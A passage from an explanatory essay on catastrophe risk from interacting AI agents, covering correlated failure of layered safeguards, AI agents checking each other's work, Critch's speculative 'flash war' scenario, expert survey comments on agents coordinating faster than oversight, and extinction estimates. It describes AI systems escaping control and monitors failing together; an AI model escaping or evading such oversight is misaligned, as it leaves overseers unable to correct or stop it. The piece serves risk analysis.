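The chance that several safeguards all fail together depends heavily on whether they fail independently. Suppose four safeguards each fail in 10% of emergencies. If the failures are independent, all four fail together in one emergency out of 10,000. If instead a shared flaw disables all four in 2% of emergencies, they all fail together about 200 times as often, even though each still fails 10% of the time when tested separately. Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence (market rules, safety standards for each agent, monitoring and regulation) and say that these would be robust if their failures were largely uncorrelated.

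That condition is hard to meet if the safeguards are themselves AI agents. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, warns that when agents built on the same model check one another's work, a shared failure can look exactly like real agreement.

### Flash war

Critch's "flash war" scenario is the clearest example of a fast, irreversible cascade. Two countries each build an AI system to watch the other's weapons, and each promises to destroy the other if attacked. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. In another, officials make the final decision, but the malfunctioning system gives them false information and they order the attack.

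The officials may not help, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each system has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of raising a convincing false alarm. With two systems, the chance of at least one such alarm over 50 years is about 10%. Officials who independently recognised nine out of ten false alarms would reduce the chance of war to about 1%, but officials who saw only the system's own data might recognise none and leave it at about 10%.

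Part of this risk would exist without interaction, because a single faulty system could launch an attack even if no other system responded. Interaction adds retaliation, which turns one attack into a war of annihilation. Interaction can also turn a small incident into a large one. If each side responds with 20% more force than it received, ten responses increase the force about sixfold. Diplomats would have ten days to stop that escalation if there were one response a day, but only ten seconds if there were one a second.

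Critch agrees that more accurate systems would make such a war less likely. But he also blames the practice of deterring threats with threats, because it means a single error could lead to disaster for both countries. Countries could reduce this danger by agreeing on ways to de-escalate, or by requiring evidence from an independent source before any attack.

The scenario shows how a catastrophe could happen in minutes, but it is highly speculative. Critch presents it as a story, gives no evidence that any country has built or plans such a system, and doesn't estimate its probability. Governments would also have to hand an irreversible decision to a machine, or to officials with no other source of information, and they have a strong reason not to, because their own survival is at stake.

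### Official assessments and numerical estimates

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. It also warned that agents make it harder for people to intervene before a failure does harm. The report has sections on loss of control, labour markets and human autonomy, but none devoted to interactions between agents, and its executive summary gives no probability of catastrophe. It uses evidence published before December 2025, so it does not cover the July incident.

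Experts disagree about how much interaction matters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, treats multi-agent risks as a separate category and quotes anonymous comments. One expert feared that people would lose track of millions of autonomous agents. Another worried less about the first AGI suddenly taking over than about many such systems coordinating faster than people could oversee them. A more optimistic expert suggested that proper controls could limit cyberattacks by groups of agents. The comments don't show how common each view is.

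Critch's figures come closer to answering the question. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he put the chance that humanity goes extinct after losing control of one of the first AGI systems at about 35%. He added a 50% chance of extinction through a gradual process in which automated industries stop needing people, which left a 15% chance of survival. In the formula above, a is 35% and b is 50/65, or about 77%.

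Some of Critch's 50% comes from human choices that isolated agents could also carry out, so it doesn't measure the risk that interaction adds. He expects the gradual process to succeed largely because 1–10% of people will knowingly tolerate the replacement of humanity, and he thinks it could happen even if AI systems obey their users. If only a fifth of the 50% depended on agents interacting, the added risk would be 10 percentage points. Critch based these forecasts on his own judgement and conversations with colleagues, not on a model that others can check.

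No cascade so far has come close to being irreversible, so the argument that interactions between agents add a lot to the risk of catastrophe depends mostly on the gradual scenarios, which are also the hardest to test. But even a small added risk could deserve separate attention, because a developer cannot remove it by making its own model safer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that failures which compound across many organisations' agents require measures that no single party can carry out.
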